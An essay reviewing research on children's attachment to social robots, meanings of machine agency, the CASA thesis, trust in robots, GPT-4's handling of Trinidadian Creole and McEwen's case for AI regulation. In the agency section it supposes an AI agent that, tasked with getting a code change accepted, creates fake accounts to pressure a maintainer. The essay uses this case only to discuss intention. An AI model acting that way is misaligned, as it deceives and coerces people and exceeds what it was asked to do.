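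In a passage excerpted by Longreads from her 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Sara Harrison describes online videos of children distraught about the shutdown, one of them wailing "I don't want her to leave." A parent hoped that Embodied would allow a couple of days for goodbyes. The distress in these videos is clearly real, but they don't show how common it was, because families are less likely to post a video of a child who isn't upset. Harrison also reports research suggesting that such robots can help children practise social skills, so for some families the loss was practical as well as emotional.

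*I don't Want You to Die* (2025) asked 72 participants who was responsible for a child's suffering when Moxie was discontinued. They named the company most often, but also its developers and marketers, parents and the government. They still saw parents as the final guardians of the child's wellbeing, and one participant advised parents to explain that Moxie "is not a living thing". That advice is honest and probably worth following, but the experiment with Nao gives little reason to expect it to spare a child much grief. Children in that experiment accepted that the robot was less humanlike and felt just as close to it.

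In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed Embodied's public statements and users' reactions online, and found that the company had no structured way of ending children's relationships with the robot. In practice, most of the work fell to parents, who had to handle the technical problems, the explanations and the child's feelings. They point out that companies carefully design the first meeting with a social robot to create a bond, but give the last one far less attention. They recommend planning the last meeting in advance so that children can detach in a healthy way.

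Some of the robots remained usable after Embodied's servers shut down on 30 January 2025. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* recounts how former Embodied engineers developed OpenMoxie, which lets owners run a server on their own computers. OpenMoxie works only on robots whose owners had installed a particular software update.

Zhao and McEwen also call for long-term support and better ways of saying goodbye. They suggest that a robot might express more "needs" as a child grows, such as asking for a charge, so that the child becomes its carer. This could well prolong attachment, but it would also produce more children like Ethan. Ethan's family only had to find the charger, but it would be unkind to encourage a child to care for a robot that a bankrupt company can switch off.

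## Adults, AI agents and the meaning of machine agency

If a robot plays a message asking to be charged, a child may fetch the cable whether or not the robot wants anything. People disagree about whether this is agency, partly because they use the word for different things. It can mean the user's own power to act, which a device can increase. It can also mean a machine's effect on an interaction, the agency people perceive in a machine, or a machine's capacity to act on its own intentions. McEwen's studies of eye trackers and robots deal with all but the last of these.

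### Four meanings, tested on a reading robot and a chatbot

The eye tracker gave most of the pupils in the Toronto classroom a working way to communicate, according to a project summary by McEwen. The children are the agents here, and so are the four-year-old who uses Luka to hear a story without waiting for a parent and the person with shaky English who uses a chatbot to write a firm letter to a landlord. The machine doesn't have to be an agent to increase its user's power to act, just as a wheelchair doesn't.

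McEwen and her co-authors call the eye tracker an active participant, by which they mean that it affects the exchange. Luka has a small effect, by reading whichever page is open. A chatbot has a larger one, because each answer changes what the user asks next. Such effects don't require intention. McEwen makes this point about social media in a Research2Reality profile, saying that nobody founded a platform to cause social anxiety or sway an election, and that such things are "the consequences of use".

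Perceived agency depends on the observer as well as the machine. Some children in the Luka study wondered whether the robot got lonely when it was switched off, which is evidence of how the children perceived it. People may perceive a lot of agency in a puppet and very little in the software that sets their airfare, although the software makes more decisions.

It is not plausible that Luka has intentions of its own, and it is not much more plausible that a chatbot does when it answers a question about the weather and then stops. The question is harder to settle when the same kind of model runs as an AI agent, choosing its own steps toward a goal it has been given. Suppose someone asks an agent to get a change accepted into a software project, and the agent chooses on its own to create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

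The model probably had an intention if an intention is a plan that guides action towards a goal, but the example does not settle the matter if an intention also requires wanting something, or being conscious of wanting it. A person supplied the goal, but that should not count for much, since employees also get most of their goals from somebody else.

### Whether adults treat computers as people

Perceived agency has the longest experimental record of the four. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed the "computers are social actors" (CASA) thesis, that people apply social rules to computers that give social cues, even when they know these are machines. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated conversational agents, lists some of the classic results. People preferred computers that flattered them. They liked a computer better if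 it praised another computer than if it praised itself, and they cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team.

Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution, arguing that people never developed a separate automatic response for machines because only living things behaved socially for most of human history. They distinguished this social response from anthropomorphism, which they took to involve a conscious belief that the machine has human traits. They held that people respond socially without that belief and that experience with computers should not weaken the response.

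The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating than when someone else does, and the students treated the computer the same way. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with only ten people in each group.

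In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated this procedure with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average was 5.7 in both groups (p = .852). Any true politeness effect is therefore unlikely to exceed about a third of a standard deviation, compared with a difference of about one and a half in the original study. This is strong evidence against a large effect for desktop computers, and against the claim that everyone responds this way regardless of experience.

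It is less clear why the effect disappeared. If participants had stopped being polite, one might expect the rating on the same computer to fall towards 4.5. Instead, the rating on the different computer was higher than in 1994. Heyselaar suggests that participants may have assumed the two machines were connected through the cloud and been polite to both, which would fit these numbers. But comparing the raw scores of Stanford students in 1994 with those of Dutch students in 2022 is risky, so I wouldn't rely much on this comparison.

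Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that CASA holds only for emergent technology. The experiment can't test this, because it used one familiar machine and no new one. The earlier studies cited in support are also questionable evidence. Heyselaar counts a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 as novel, but treats a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as no longer novel, even though few people had a robot at home in 2021. Unless researchers measure beforehand how novel a machine is to each participant, they can too easily label it new or old to fit the result.

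Other researchers have tried to defend parts of the thesis. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to large language models, accepts Heyselaar's result but argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The 1994 computer had no voice or face and never called itself "I". The point about cues seems stronger, because it will still hold once people are used to chatbots.

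A revised version of CASA drops the idea that people borrow their manners from human conversation. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains that frequent users of these systems may develop "human-media" scripts, which are habits specific to dealing with machines. Someone who types "please" to a chatbot might then be following a habit that works with chatbots, without treating it as a person, even unconsciously. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any regular behaviour towards a machine could count as a script.

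### Whether trust in robots resembles trust in people

In the robot project, McEwen asks whether trust between people and robots follows the pattern of trust between people. She cites Lee and See (2004), who held that the two kinds of trust differ, and Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), who thought that people can trust technology much as they trust each other, with decision making as the main difference. McEwen adds that findings on automated machines may not apply to robots, which have bodies and can use gestures and facial expressions.

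McEwen's own publication list, which runs to January 2026, includes a 2024 review of trust in AI investment services but no experiment with adults and a humanoid robot. The evidence has to come from other researchers, and most of it suggests that the pattern differs. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of social mindfulness, in which a considerate person takes an item that leaves the next person a choice. Participants did not show robots the same consideration as humans, even after the researchers adjusted the setting and the items. The paper also cites experiments in which people trusted robots differently from humans in a game where they entrusted coins to a partner. People also cooperated less with robots than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

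These tasks do not separate trust from generosity. A robot has no use for coins and is unaffected by which pen is left on the table, so a participant who trusted it completely would still have little reason to be nice to it. A better test of McEwen's question would make the participant depend on the robot. The robot could give advice, get something wrong and then apologise, and researchers could see whether trust falls and recovers as it does when a person makes the same mistake.

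Two experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues show how far people will go in harming a robot. One was based on Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which participants were told to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Some of Milgram's participants refused to continue. Eleanor Sandry points out in *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots* that when the victim was a robot, every participant went up to the highest shock. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people automatically treat robots as people.

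The other experiment is more favourable to CASA. Sandry describes it in *Aliveness and the Off-switch in Human-Robot Relations*. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind alongside iCat, a robot with an expressive face, while an experimenter secretly controlled it. iCat was polite to some participants and insisted on taking its turn with others, and its suggestions were either clever or poor. Afterwards the experimenter told each participant that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality, then asked them to do it. iCat begged to stay on, and its voice slowed as the participant turned the dial.

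Everyone eventually switched iCat off, but many hesitated, especially those who had played with the clever, polite version. All the participants had heard the same warning about its memory, so the warning alone does not explain why hesitation differed between versions. Those who hesitated may have felt sorry for iCat or been reluctant to destroy a good Mastermind player. At most, their hesitation is evidence that they perceived the robot as having agency, because the intentions behind its moves were the experimenter's.

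### Sandry's case for robots that are not like people

Sandry, a communication scholar at Curtin University in Australia, thinks comparing robots with people is often the wrong place to start. Designers such as Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet, have assumed that people communicate most easily with something familiar. Sandry traces this assumption to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that people understand an unfamiliar body by pairing it with one they know. But Husserl could not say how similar the two bodies must be. A very humanlike robot may also make people uneasy or lead them to expect more than it can do.

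Sandry's main counterexample is the bomb-disposal robot. PackBots and Talons look like small tracked vehicles, and a human operator controls almost everything they do. The teams that use them still come to regard particular robots as valued members, and want a damaged one repaired rather than replaced. She concludes that a robot can be social without a face. She recommends "tempered" anthropomorphism, in which people respond to the robot as a kind of teammate while remembering that it is a machine with abilities they lack.

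Unlike the transmission model and CASA, the phenomenological tradition Sandry draws on treats communication as an encounter with otherness. On this view, two parties can communicate without sharing a language or exchanging precise information, as long as one is open to the other and respects its difference. Recognising a robot's agency then means taking its responses seriously as those of something unlike a person. If a robot can sense things its teammates can't, they should sometimes let it correct their judgement.

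That last piece of advice seems right, and it suggests a different answer to McEwen's question about trust. A soldier should trust a robot's sensor according to how often the sensor is right, which has little to do with whether the robot seems friendly. I am less sure that the soldier needs the language of otherness. A good crane operator knows what the crane can do that a person can't, without respecting the crane. Too much attachment to a bomb-disposal robot would also defeat its purpose, which is that the team can send it to be blown up instead of a person.

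Sandry sees this danger, so she wants robots to keep reminding people that they are machines. Designers seem to find this hard. The team behind Jibo, a home robot shaped rather like a lamp, gave it a slightly mechanical voice to remind people that it was a machine. But they also marketed it as "one of the family" and had it give a different answer each day when someone asked what it had dreamt.

### Trinidadian English and AI in art

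The machines in McEwen's recent work are language models. In *GPT-4-Trinis* (2024), Jackson, Beekhuizen, Zhao and McEwen tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 handled Trinidadian English Creole, which overlaps with standard English but has its own grammar, spelling and vocabulary. They asked the model 18 questions in both varieties, had it translate 29 sentences into the creole and 34 into standard English, and had it identify the language of the prompts.

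GPT-4's answers were comparable in content and detail whether the question was in standard English or the creole. It was much worse at producing the creole, and only 39% of its creole sentences were fully grammatical. It identified standard English every time but recognised the creole only 21% of the time, and sometimes labelled it English with "errors" and corrected it. For the debate about partners, this means a Trinidadian user could get a good answer from a system that also treated her way of speaking as a mistake.

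Eighteen questions are too few to rule out a modest difference in quality, and other researchers found bigger problems. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and concluded that the models reinforce discrimination against dialects. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) gave several models equivalent questions in different dialects, including African American Vernacular English, and found that accuracy dropped notably for one dialect.

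Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so these results are not a guide to what a Trinidadian user would meet in late 2026. Repeating the 18 questions on a current model would take little work. Jackson and colleagues planned to work with Trinidadians on training the model, and McEwen lists a follow-up chapter with the subtitle "Fine-tuning an LLM on the grammar of an underrepresented English variety", which was due to appear in Luttrell and Bowman (2026), *Provoking Generative AI Futures*, an open-access collection on AI and the media.

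Oulikhanian, Merikhi and McEwen published a conference paper in 2024 titled *Shared Spaces of Creation: Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence's Creative Agency in the Artistic Process*. In 2025, Jaime Banks, Nicole Krämer and McEwen published an introduction titled "Humans and Generative AI" in the journal *Technology, Mind and Behavior*.

To study creative agency, other researchers interviewed 18 Finnish artists who work with AI. They concluded that the agency of artist and machine develops together, from preparing the data, through training, to choosing which results to keep. Agency here means having an effect on the exchange. This fits how such art is made, but it does not show that the AI intended anything by the picture, and only the artist decides which few results to keep.

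### Whether AI is intelligent and whether to regulate it

*AI is not intelligent and needs regulation now* (McEwen, 2023) presents the two separate claims in its title to a general audience. It appeared in *The Hill Times*, a newspaper about Canadian politics, on 27 September 2023. McEwen begins by saying that the word "intelligence" has no place in the term "artificial intelligence", then writes more cautiously that what machines do is "at the moment less about intelligence and more about fast pattern recognition". She says that human brains also work on data, but that they take account of context, subtext and perspective, which AI lacks.

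The cautious version was defensible in 2023 but is hard to defend now. As early as July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the systems had no published solutions to copy, and each problem required a full written proof.

All this may still be pattern recognition, but if so, pattern recognition is enough to solve unfamiliar problems that stump most mathematics students, and it no longer makes sense to contrast it with intelligence. McEwen's point about subtext and perspective holds up better, because a proof does not test whether a system notices that somebody is being sarcastic or is close to tears. She also limits her claim with the words "at the moment", which leaves her free to change her mind. The later talks she lists include a keynote on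 AI opportunities, ethics and public attitudes to safety in Hong Kong in November 2024, and "AI for Good", with S. Verma, in May 2025.

McEwen argues for regulation mainly because of the danger of deception. She mentions fake videos of Hillary Clinton endorsing Ron DeSantis and of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, and argues that such material erodes the trust on which democracies depend. She warns that without meaningful regulation, it will become easier for an average person to cause serious public harm. The agency that worries her here is the user's power to act, which the technology increases. She valued the same effect in the eye tracker, which lets a child ask for water.

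This argument does not depend on the claim about intelligence. A fake video does the same damage whether or not the program that made it is intelligent, and more capable systems would probably strengthen the case for rules. McEwen connects the two claims by arguing that AI lacks context "and therefore moral frameworks", and that this makes it an efficient tool for people who want to do harm. I don't think this follows. A con artist reads context and subtext extremely well and has no scruples, and an AI system that read them better would be more useful to a con artist.

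McEwen offers the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications commission, as a model for regulation. She contrasts it with the decision in the early 1990s to leave the internet largely alone. But the CRTC deals with a limited number of companies that it can identify and license, while she worries about what an average person could do. The comparison works better for rules on the companies that build AI models than for rules on everyone who uses them. The article does not say which she wants.

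### A partner that is not intelligent

McEwen called the eye tracker a communicative partner in 2020 and denied that AI was intelligent in 2023. These statements are consistent if a communicative partner is anything that takes in messages, responds and affects the exchange, because the eye tracker does all three without needing to be intelligent. A system that proved theorems without communicating with anyone could likewise be intelligent without being a communicative partner.

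They are harder to reconcile if partnership requires mutual understanding, the condition that the eye-gaze paper took from Luhmann. The eye tracker does not meet that condition, and neither does a chatbot if AI lacks context, subtext and perspective. McEwen would then have to give up either Luhmann's condition or the claim that the eye tracker was a partner. Giving up the condition seems easier, because her classroom evidence never depended on the device understanding anything. But a chatbot could then count as a partner whether or not it understands the person typing.
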